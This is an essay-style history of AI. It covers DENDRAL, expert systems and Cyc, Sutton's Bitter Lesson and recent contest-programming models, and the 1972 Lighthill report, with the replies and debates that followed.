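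The planning rule for ketones shows what the chemists contributed. A ketone has a carbon atom with an oxygen attached, together weighing 28 units, between two chains of carbon and hydrogen. In the ketone 3-nonanone the chains weigh 29 and 85, so the whole molecule weighs 142. The molecule tends to break on one side or the other of the pair, which gives pieces of 29 and 85 without the pair and 57 and 113 with it. The last two add up to 170, which is 142 + 28. The rule therefore looks for two masses whose sum is 28 more than the whole molecule, then checks for strong signals 28 below each, which, if present, give the weights of both chains. There are 1,936 ways to join the atoms of 3-nonanone. With the plan, the generator produced seven, and the test ranked the right one first.

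Lederberg supplied the early chemistry himself, then showed the program to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry at Stanford. Djerassi could see that the program contained little chemistry, but it ran, and he assigned chemists from his laboratory to the project. One of them, Alan Duffield, worked almost daily with Bruce Buchanan of the DENDRAL group. Buchanan's job was to find out which facts and rules of thumb the chemists relied on that the program still lacked. Researchers later called this work knowledge engineering.

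### Counting the candidates

The number of candidates grows quickly with the size of the molecule. Amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, have 8 possible structures with four carbon atoms, 1,238 with ten and over 14 million with twenty. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), published counts for dozens of compounds, including these:

| Compound | Possible structures | Left by the mass spectrum rules | Left after adding the NMR rules |
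|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-n-pentyl amine | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl amine | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl amine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a second kind of measurement, often shows how many methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens) a molecule has. Where the last column gives 1, the plan had already determined the answer, so there was nothing left to search. The amine problems took about half a second each on average. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised rules could be as much as 30,000 times faster than the program's most general methods.

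These counts became the favourite evidence for putting specialist knowledge into programs. They are impressive, but knowledge does not deserve all the credit for the final step. The program cut the candidates for the last amine in the table from over a million to one partly because it received data from another instrument. The rules made it possible to use those data, but no rules could have identified the compound from the mass spectrum alone, and neither could human experts. The compounds were also fairly simple, with no rings of atoms.

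### Specialists on a switch

Feigenbaum and his colleagues distinguished a program's generality, the range of problems it can handle, from its expertness, the quality of its answers and the resources needed to produce them. They started with a general design. The generator could list any structure of the kinds they studied, and the testing theory could handle any of them, but the generator produced too many candidates and the test took too much computation to run on them all.

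The DENDRAL researchers tried applying the full theory to half-built structures, so that the program could drop bad ones early. This failed because the theory was slow and the program had to use it constantly. The theory was also best at predicting what happens at the ends of a molecule, but the generator built molecules from the middle outwards. They succeeded by using fast rules written for one chemical family at a time. The program matched the best chemists in a few families, though they wrote that in most of chemistry it "performs as a novice, or worse".

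This was the same trade-off between generality and power that GPS had run into. One response, then called the "big switch", was that a general problem solver is just a collection of specialists and a switch for choosing among them. Its supporters pointed out that people specialize too, since a chess master is seldom also an expert in algebra.

Feigenbaum and his colleagues took a middle position. In DENDRAL the specialists worked alongside the general methods, and the program used the general ones by default if no specialist fitted. They had also written a program that used the general theory to work out planning rules for new families, such as alcohols and sulphur compounds, so people no longer had to draw every rule out of an expert. They suggested that the most important part of human generality may be the ability to learn a speciality when needed. The 1971 paper therefore kept the general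 goal but moved generality from solving problems to learning how to solve them, which is close to what Turing had wanted.

The stronger claim, the generalisation that "knowledge is power", came later. In a note with Stanford's archive copy, Feigenbaum calls the 1971 paper its first publication. By 1987 it had become the Knowledge Principle, which Lenat and Feigenbaum set out in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. The principle is that a system performs a complex task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use, and that only a small part of that knowledge can be made to work across subjects without losing most of its power. They contrasted this with the Advice Taker, which they thought had relied on reasoning.

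The contrast is a little unfair to McCarthy, who wanted to give his program many facts, but opinion did change. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1982) listed the disputes that had divided the field. He dated "Search versus Knowledge" to 1965–80 and described its result as an apparent "paradigm shift".

Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded from the Knowledge Principle that a general machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge, so the goal of general intelligence must wait until people have spent a long time collecting it. Lindsay and colleagues drew a practical lesson, that one can build useful systems by "lowering one's sights" from broad problems to a particular one. For those who wanted only a useful system, as most of the companies that built them did, this amounted to giving up the goal. Lindsay and his colleagues, who included Feigenbaum and Lederberg,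 conceded that DENDRAL's success did not settle which approach to AI was better.

DENDRAL could not settle whether specialized knowledge or general methods mattered more, because it needed both. Its planning rules could safely rule out millions of chemical structures only because a general method guaranteed that the correct one was on the list.

### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on choosing antibiotics. It held several hundred rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion, with this much confidence". Under one rule, an organism that stained a certain way, was round and grew in chains was probably a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from the question. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could identify it, checked whether their conditions held, and asked the doctor for any finding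 it could not deduce.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis, chosen by a physician unfamiliar with its methods. They collected ten prescriptions for each patient: one from MYCIN, five from specialists on the Stanford faculty, three from less senior people, and one from the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside experts on meningitis then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

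The experts found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of their judgements. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and a medical student scored 30%. Eight experts judged each prescriber's choices for ten patients, so MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50. That difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but it is fair to conclude that it did as well as specialists on this disease. Concealing the computer's presence mattered because the experts often disagreed with one another and might easily have marked down a prescription they knew came from a machine.

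The test of MYCIN began after the doctor had suspected meningitis and sent off the right samples. MYCIN had no rules for those steps. Doctors never used the program in routine care.

Companies had more success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, which called it XCON and used it from 1981. DEC's customers chose the parts of their computers, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how to fit the parts together. According to *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003), it saved DEC "millions of dollars a year", and a widely repeated estimate is $40 million a year by 1986. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison like MYCIN's, but DEC kept paying for years to extend the program, which suggests that it was worth having. By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems, in fields from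 geology to financial services.

### Brittle and expensive

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) identified brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge as two limits on expert systems. "Brittle" was McCarthy's word for programs that are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually give no sign that they have reached it. MYCIN covered blood infections, meningitis and cystitis. When a user asked how to treat a kind of pneumonia, it did print a warning that it would treat any other infection like a blood infection, and then listed drugs. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

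The narrowness was partly deliberate. A factory scheduling program might treat each milling machine as a single unit that is either free or busy, since that is all the schedulers need. If somebody drills a hole through a machine's base plate, most people will realise that it can still take large parts but that small ones may fall through. The program has no description of the base plate, so it cannot reach that conclusion. Leaving out such details made expert systems fast and cheap to build, but useless in situations their builders had not foreseen.

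For the same reason, engineers could not make a general machine by connecting many expert systems. Each system simplified time, place and cause to suit its own task, and these simplifications did not match. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that the hope of connecting hundreds of systems had failed because the "glue" between them would need to contain most of everyday knowledge, which is a serious objection to the big switch.

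Expert systems also took work to maintain. DEC kept bringing out new products, and by 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules. Its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year, or roughly a dozen each working day, and any change might upset other rules. MYCIN's subject changed more slowly, but somebody would still have had to revise the program for each new drug.

By the mid-1980s, many companies had formed to sell expert systems, and attendance at the main American AI conference had soared. A bust followed, which Menzies compares to the collapse of internet companies around 2000. By the mid-1990s, attendance had settled far below its peak. Useful systems survived, often without anyone calling them AI.

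### Cyc: general knowledge by hand

Douglas Lenat thought narrow programs needed more knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Texas, to enter by hand the everyday knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge fails. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the idea behind it the Breadth Hypothesis. They argued that an intelligent problem solver facing something new uses increasingly general knowledge, or an analogy from a distant subject. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar broken circuit may think of leaks in water pipes, or just switch it off and on again.

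Lenat and colleagues planned to start with about 400 articles of very different kinds from a one-volume encyclopedia. They cared less about the facts in the articles than about what the writers had assumed readers already knew. An article on coke, the fuel, describes how people make it from coal and use it to extract metal from ore. Readers must already know that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that nobody would run the process unless the metal were worth more than the coke and the ore. A staff of 10 to 50 people would then add about 30,000 more articles, copying the most similar existing entry each time and editing it.

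Even short sentences were hard work. The team found six things that "grebes have small wings" might mean. The wings might be small compared with a metre stick, with other water birds' wings or with the rest of the grebe, for example, and each meaning needed its own kind of entry. (The writer meant that grebes' wings are small for their bodies, by the standards of water birds.)

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that Cyc would need fewer than a million frames, or entries for separate concepts, and would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade to build. One argument for the number of frames was Minsky's guess that people lay down about four lasting memories an hour, which makes 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the system then to know enough to learn by reading, to reach human breadth and depth of knowledge after perhaps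 another decade, and finally to go beyond human knowledge by doing its own research.

The estimate was far too low. By the early 2020s Lenat put Cyc at some 30 million rules, after about 2,000 person-years of work, yet it had never begun to learn mainly by reading. Lenat did not regard Cyc as a failure. In a 2023 paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus, published weeks before he died, he argued that language models give plausible answers without reliable reasoning, whereas Cyc can show every step of a deduction, and that the two should work together. The models could translate English into Cyc's formal language, a task that had always taken people a great deal of time.

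Cyc's long chains of explicit deductions are an advantage where someone has to check the reasoning. But the project was a test of the Breadth Hypothesis, and it produced little evidence of the predicted acceleration. Its supporters could reply that nobody knows how much knowledge is enough, but that makes the hypothesis very hard to refute.

Language models started by learning from text, whereas Lenat's group had expected that people would need to enter knowledge before programs could learn by reading. In 1985 the group wrote that an electronic encyclopedia would be of little use because programs of the time could draw practically nothing from raw text. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum also mocked researchers who hoped for one simple key to intelligence, and they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes.

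### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the study of machines that learn from reward, drew the opposite lesson in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation win in the end, by a large margin. In his account, researchers find it satisfying to build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and this helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he recommended two methods, search and learning.

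Sutton's argument depends on computation getting much cheaper over a period longer than a typical research project. DENDRAL shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. If a modern computer took a thousandth of a second to test a structure, it could check all 14.7 million for the twenty-carbon amine in about four hours, without any planning rules. But each extra carbon atom multiplies the number of amines by about 2.6, so the same check with thirty carbons would take more than six years. Cheaper computing makes it possible to search larger molecules exhaustively, but the number of structures still grows exponentially. Sutton would answer that a machine should learn the rules for narrowing the search from data instead of getting them from Buchanan and Duffield.

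Brooks replied within days that people were still part of the process. They design the networks and collect the data, and some image-recognition networks have a built-in assumption that a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. This is true, but such an assumption applies to millions of pictures, so it is much more general than a rule that covers only ketones.

Sutton's lesson and the Knowledge Principle are more compatible than they look. Language models contain a great deal of specific knowledge and would be useless without it, as Feigenbaum would have predicted. The expert-system builders were wrong to believe that people would have to write that knowledge down.

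In February 2025, OpenAI published a fairly direct test comparing three of its models, which reason at length before they answer. It tested them on Codeforces, a programming contest website that rates players much as chess does, and on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students.

| Model | Specialisation | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
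| o1 | None | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi | Extra training in programming, plus a selection method designed by hand | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | None | 2724 | 396 |

The specialised system, o1-ioi, worked somewhat like DENDRAL. It generated thousands of candidate programs for each problem, and a hand-designed procedure chose up to 50 to submit. It competed under the official rules and finished around the middle of the field. The later general model, o3, had no such procedure. Its score would have won a gold medal, although OpenAI ran that test after the event. While reasoning, o3 sometimes wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of a fast one, a technique nobody had built in for the contest.

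The result fits Sutton's account of what happens over time. Specialising still helped, since o1-ioi was far better than o1, the model it came from. Anyone who needed the best contest programmer in the summer of 2024 was right to specialise, though the advantage lasted only months. The models also differed in age and training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of generality from the effect of using a newer model.

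Specialised systems keep their lead longer where the evidence is not text. The outstanding example in biology is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem similar to DENDRAL's. In 2026 a chat assistant still gets better results by running such a program than by predicting the shape itself. AlphaFold is as narrow as DENDRAL was, and its designers built in some knowledge of geometry and evolution. But instead of writing rules for each family of proteins, they trained the program on about 170,000 known structures, which laboratories had worked out over half a century.

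## The Lighthill report, 1972–1974: a verdict against the general goal

In 1972 Sir James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities. He was the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, an authority on the flow of air and water, and had never worked on AI. DENDRAL was one of the few AI programs that impressed him. Feigenbaum's group had learned from it that a program needs a great deal of specialist knowledge. Lighthill agreed, and also concluded that the general goal was out of reach and that AI was barely a single subject.

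### An outsider's report

The council was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and the two main British groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how members of Michie's department at Edinburgh also fell out over administrative duties and access to equipment. The university considered moving Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the department's leading members, into a separate department with his research group. Longuet-Higgins was a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind.

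The council's chairman, Sir Brian Flowers, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) reports that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. He finished the report in July 1972 and called it a highly personal view by a lay person.

The report was less independent than it looked. Agar, a historian who worked from Lighthill's papers, argues that the council steered Lighthill early on. Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The council's own computing committee had just recommended more support for machine intelligence. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, complained that Flowers had commissioned Lighthill personally, outside the council's usual procedure.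 Michie had a grievance, but the historians largely support his account. This is a good reason to distrust the report as a basis for policy, though some of Lighthill's arguments were right.

### Automation, the brain and the bridge

The council published the report in 1973 together with four replies, and all of them are in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term purpose:

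- **A, advanced automation:** using machines in place of people for specific purposes, such as reading print, recognising speech, assembling products or working out chemical structures.
- **B, the bridge between A and C:** "building robots", by which he meant any device or program that mimics some human functions without doing a useful job.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** building models of the brain and mind and comparing them with experiments.

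By this definition a program that plays chess is a robot, and a mechanical arm that packs parcels in a factory belongs to A.

Lighthill thought that A and C both had clear aims, but that each had more in common with neighbouring fields than with the other. Automation belonged with control engineering and computer science, and models of the brain belonged with biology and psychology. Only B connected them, so the case for treating AI as one field depended on B, which also contained the general goal. Agar finds it ironic that Michie had himself drawn the field as a dumbbell in a 1960s report, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar.

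### Knowledge against generality

Lighthill first looked at why some programs worked. DENDRAL did well because its builders had studied in detail how molecules break up. Chess programs owed their modest skill to a formula for scoring positions that people had built from human experience of the game. In Lighthill's view, the computer contributed speed, reliability and what he called "biddability", while people supplied the intelligence.

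Programs designed to handle many subjects could not rely on knowledge specific to one subject, so they had to search, and the combinatorial explosion soon cancelled out any gain from a faster computer. Lighthill thought the failure to recognise this was the main general cause of disappointment. He found the evidence somewhat encouraging for highly specialised programs and "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones. The general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity", seemed to him "as remote as ever".

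Turing, Newell and Simon had all seen work on particular problems as a way towards general intelligence. Lighthill took each narrow success as evidence against that view, because the program had succeeded by giving up generality.

He supported this with a survey of the results after 25 years:

- The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs in English county clubs.
- Speech recognition worked only for a very small vocabulary, and programs could improve by learning only on something as limited as the ten digits.
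- Reading printed characters had been surprisingly difficult, and reading handwriting seemed completely out of reach.
- Machine translation had used up enormous sums with very little useful result.
- Robots needed a great deal of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. Engineers were struggling to give them the coordination of eye and hand that an octopus can learn.

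For comparison, Lighthill cited a British company's automatic landing system, which used ordinary control engineering and landed aircraft better than pilots did. The regulator had required a failure rate below one in ten million.

Lighthill also quoted, without naming them, respected scientists who had written to him in 1972. They thought that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported that most people who had studied problem-solving programs thought it unrealistic to expect such general systems in the twentieth century. Lighthill was right about the date, since no such system was built by 2000.

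Lighthill showed that successful programs needed a lot of knowledge, which people had supplied, and he inferred that a program must be either knowledgeable or general. That follows only if machines cannot acquire knowledge for themselves. The assumption was natural in 1972, when they hardly could, and Dreyfus had made much the same one. But Lighthill had no argument that better learning methods were impossible. Language models later combined specialist knowledge with generality by learning that knowledge from text.

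Lighthill also warned that people might overvalue the goal because it was hard to reach. He wrote that problem solving is only a small part of what makes people effective, and that without feelings and relationships there is no way to see which problems are the right ones to solve.

### Winograd's table of blocks

Some researchers told Lighthill that they would have agreed with him before they read a doctoral thesis by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Winograd's program, SHRDLU, simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A person typed requests in English, and the program carried them out in the simulation. It could also answer questions about the objects on the table and its earlier actions. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it did not understand which one was meant.

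SHRDLU used its knowledge of the table while working out the grammar of a sentence. For example, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean either that a blue pyramid standing on a block should go into the box, or that a blue pyramid should go onto a block in the box. The program checked its model of the table and dropped the first reading if no blue pyramid was standing on a block.

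Lighthill devoted a postscript to the thesis and praised it much more than any other work. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a tiny subject. The program could settle ambiguities by proving theorems about the table only because the table held so little, and in a much wider world the same method would run into the combinatorial explosion. He therefore counted the thesis mainly as a contribution to the study of how people use language, which put its value in category C.

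*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, repeats an example of Winograd's that shows how much wider that world is. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". In the first sentence "they" are the councilmen and in the second they are the women, and a reader knows this from a general acquaintance with politics. (Levesque's test of common sense takes its name and form from this pair.) Michie concluded that only a system with knowledge could translate such sentences, and that the knowledge needed was limited only by what their writers knew.

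Lighthill was right about SHRDLU, Winograd's program for conversing about blocks on a simulated table. Nobody extended its methods to ordinary conversation, and Winograd later lost faith in the approach. Machines can now work out who "they" refers to in a sentence, but researchers did not achieve this by adding more objects to SHRDLU's simulated world.

### Four replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He kept Lighthill's three categories but said that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what general principles they share, whether or not those mechanisms occur in animals or have industrial uses. He argued that new ideas had mostly come from B and passed to the other two categories. For example, basic AI had produced programming languages for handling lists of symbols, which were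 now useful throughout computing.

Sutherland also defended work on robots. He argued that a person who types in a description of a scene has already done much of the work of seeing it, without noticing, and that researchers discovered how messy real images are only when they connected cameras to computers. Lighthill had suggested, half seriously, that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

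Sutherland said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that heuristics existed to deal with it. The open question was how to give a program general heuristics from which it could develop specific ones for each new subject. He admitted that no solution was in sight, but thought it too early to say that none existed. His account was better than Lighthill's, which treated an unsolved problem as if it had been proved unsolvable. But Sutherland also judged much British work to be about seven years behind the best American laboratories, and advised against spending a sum like £1 million on it at once.

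Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. He doubted there was any middle ground between studying people and making machines do useful things, unless it was making machines do "complicated and useless things". He also denied that AI had invented many of the techniques its defenders claimed for it. But he mentioned one general principle that AI researchers had found, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about searching for the shortest route.

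Their method always extends the route with the smallest sum of distance so far and estimated distance left. If the estimate is never too high, the theorem guarantees that the first complete route the method chooses is the shortest. On a road map, the straight-line distance is never too high because no road can be shorter. Suppose the method has chosen a complete route of 100 km. Every unfinished route then has an estimated total of at least 100 km, and since the estimates are never too high, none of them can turn out shorter. The theorem applies to road maps, sliding-tile puzzles and the movements of a robot. Needham didn't think there were many more results of this kind to find, but this is the sort of result that Sutherland had in mind.

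Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill against his own department's main line of work. He thought AI's chief scientific value was what it could reveal about human thought, and he suggested the name "cognitive science" for the subjects involved, including linguistics and psychology. But he had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of B, because so many human skills seem to depend on instantly combining a wide range of knowledge.

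Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, whose names appeared in his acknowledgements only because he had read their work. He also compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, which are used to test aerodynamic theories. AI lacked an equivalent theory of intelligence, and robots were test equipment for developing one. The comparison is good, but it depends on there being such a theory to find. The systems of 2026 work without one and were developed largely by trial and error on a huge scale.

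### The televised debate

In 1973 Lighthill defended his views before an audience at the Royal Institution in London, against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh. *BBC TV* (AIAI, University of Edinburgh, 2017) dates the BBC's programme to June. The programme's listing is titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*.

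McCarthy (1973), in *Outline of Debate Presentation*, defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, independent of applications and of how people or animals carry them out. He thought showing there were real questions about such mechanisms would be enough to refute Lighthill, who had not even considered the possibility.

Lighthill argued that if the bridge work were any good, it would have found more applications by then. McCarthy (1990) recalled answering that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Turbulence was close to Lighthill's own speciality, but he replied that it was time to give up on it, which left McCarthy "completely floored". Other researchers kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances.

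McCarthy regretted that the BBC had cut this exchange, because it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. At the time, though, McCarthy (1974) had told the producer that the editing was fair.

### McCarthy's review

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his review of the published report, McCarthy wrote that Lighthill's categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity, and that Lighthill had missed the possibility that AI has goals of its own. McCarthy treated intelligence as a separate subject because, he argued, the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Any solver also has to pick out the relevant facts from everything it knows and split a large problem into parts.

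McCarthy also had a good answer on automatic landing. The conventional system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and someone guaranteed an empty runway. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, a machine would have to find the strip by sight, tell it from a road, and watch for cows and potholes. McCarthy thought this would need AI, and that driving a car in ordinary surroundings would be even harder. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and they rely on neural networks to recognise what is around them.

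In the last part of the review, headed "Did We Deserve It?", McCarthy answered that AI researchers did, in part. He said much of their work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining which mechanisms made it possible or why they sometimes fail.

McCarthy also criticised people who invented a general scheme and believed it would handle any problem once given the knowledge. His examples included GPS and PLANNER, the programming language behind Winograd's program. In both cases, he wrote, this belief had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels by certain times, and the predictions had failed. He still expected people to keep inventing such schemes and thought that "most likely, one of them will eventually prove adequate". He only asked the inventors to be more guarded.

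McCarthy was more careful than Lighthill, who doubted the goal because predictions had failed. McCarthy blamed particular schemes and kept the goal. He judged methods less well, again counting sequence prediction, the basis of today's language models, among the approaches that researchers had tentatively rejected.

McCarthy was guarded about his own forecasts, except for an earlier £250 bet that by 1978 a program would play chess much better than the amateurs Lighthill described. He later lost the bet.

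### Michie's poll

The optimists who wrote to Lighthill were not typical. In the *Nature* article, Michie reported the 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from which Muehlhauser took his percentages. About three quarters of them thought a computer with adult human intelligence was more than 20 years away. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022.

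Like Lighthill, most of those polled therefore expected human-level AI no earlier than the twenty-first century, if at all. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), researchers in the field who surveyed expert opinion in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, also called machines "still remote" from human thought. Unlike Lighthill, these researchers wanted to continue the work.

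Michie's poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most respondents thought that success would enrich human culture rather than cause it to wither.

These figures have several weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says very little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He did not explain how the 67 people were chosen. The question about dates seems to have offered only five answers, so somebody who expected 35 years had to round to 20 or 50, and the median could easily be a decade out. Grace counts 63 answers to that question. The question about takeover gave no date, and a person might well think the risk negligible for a century and substantial after that.

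Whether the median forecast of 2022 came true depends on what counts as adult intelligence. Machines in 2026 can outdo most adults in written examinations but cannot do most kinds of skilled manual work. Still, 2022 was a far better guess than Simon's, which was 1985 at the latest, and better than the guess of the scientists who had written to Lighthill.

### British money and the "AI winter"

Michie's department had built a robot called Freddy, which could assemble a wooden toy car from a heap of parts. Lighthill saw it when he visited Edinburgh in 1972 but, according to Michie, did not want to see it run or have its project leaders explain it. In his 1973 reply, however, Michie seems to imply that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work. The project lost its support in February 1973, about two months before the report was published. Michie writes that most of the trained researchers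 who lost their jobs found new ones overseas, and that the best were the most likely to leave.

Bushell says that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974. Some research continued, but Chilton Computing says the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. The next large effort was the Alvey programme of the 1980s. Its organisers called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and Michie thought they did so to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

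Lighthill remembered the effects differently. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, he claimed that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish because it let the university sideline Michie. The same year, Needham and a colleague recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that Edinburgh was still worth building up but was short of both.

Many popular accounts go further and blame the report for a worldwide "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes this in Communications of the ACM. The American military's research agency did become stricter about funding AI in those years, but a 1973 law had barred it from funding work without a direct military use. Congress passed that law because it was worried about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War. Haigh finds it unclear whether, or how far, an attack on one controversial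 British laboratory led to cuts elsewhere.

Haigh also looked for signs that the field shrank and found that it grew. SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, had 1,241 members when the report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s. In Haigh's view, the few famous laboratories that depended on military money suffered most, and their members later wrote the memoirs. He places the real AI winter after the expert systems boom of the 1980s.

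Haigh's figures are good evidence against a general decline, but society membership measures interest rather than money, and most members were probably American, so the figures are compatible with a severe funding cut in Britain. The claim that the Lighthill report badly damaged basic AI research in Britain for most of a decade is well supported, but the claim of a similar decline in the rest of the world is not.

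### Lighthill's forecast for 1997

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. He predicted that over the next 25 years, work in A and C would progress substantially wherever researchers tied it closely to a practical field or to the study of the brain. He expected general-purpose robots to keep disappointing, losing first prestige and then funding, and AI to split up. The table compares some of his 1972 judgements with later events.

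| Task | Lighthill in 1972 | Around 1997 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | Seems completely out of reach | American banks use neural networks to read the amounts on cheques | Phones turn ordinary handwriting into text |
| Recognising speech | Works for very small vocabularies | Dictation programs for ordinary speech go on sale | Phones transcribe most speakers of major languages |
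| Translation | Poor prospects for a versatile program | Free translation on the web, with rough results | Good for everyday texts in major languages |
| Eye and hand | Negligible hope of approaching human levels | Factory robots mostly repeat fixed movements | Robots do some household chores in demonstrations, but most skilled manual work is beyond them |

Lighthill was too pessimistic about handwriting and speech recognition, even over the 25 years his forecast covered. He also expected progress to come from giving programs more detailed knowledge of each subject, but speech recognition improved when researchers relied less on linguists' rules and more on statistics from recordings.

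Lighthill said in a 1986 interview that AI had developed much as he had forecast, but Michie wrote in 1990 that events had not confirmed the forecast. Both were partly right. Researchers on vision, speech and robotics set up their own conferences, and many lost interest in human-level AI, but AI kept its name, journals and university departments.

The strongest evidence against Lighthill is that the most important advance of the period came from the bridge. In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists in San Diego used artificial neural networks to model human thinking. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who were connected with the group, showed how well a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. Engineers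 still train language models this way. Hinton had begun a doctorate at Edinburgh under Longuet-Higgins in 1972, and went to the United States after finding it hard to get research money in Britain.

### The Grandmasters of everyday life

Lighthill's judgement has held up best on the coordination of eye and hand. Michie gave a reason in his 1973 article. A chess amateur can see that a Grandmaster's game is deep, because the amateur plays badly. But there are no amateurs at finding their way around a room or fitting objects together, because everyone has practised these things for most of their waking life. People no longer notice the skill, and they think that what feels easy must be simple. Michie called robotics research a swift and certain cure for this mistake.

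He contrasted the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon with an imaginary robot sent to the tobacconist. A few equations describe the spacecraft's world, so programmers could prepare for nearly every situation. The robot might find the front door locked or the stairs blocked, and no one can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

The observation is usually named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move. Abstract reasoning is recent, and probably seems hard to people because they are not yet very good at it.

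Moravec's point that skills easy for small children are hard for machines is a useful rule with large exceptions. Small children recognise faces and understand speech without effort, and machines now do both well. The exceptions seem to be skills that people had already recorded in large quantities. The internet supplied billions of pictures and sentences, but hardly any data on how hard fingers press when holding an egg.

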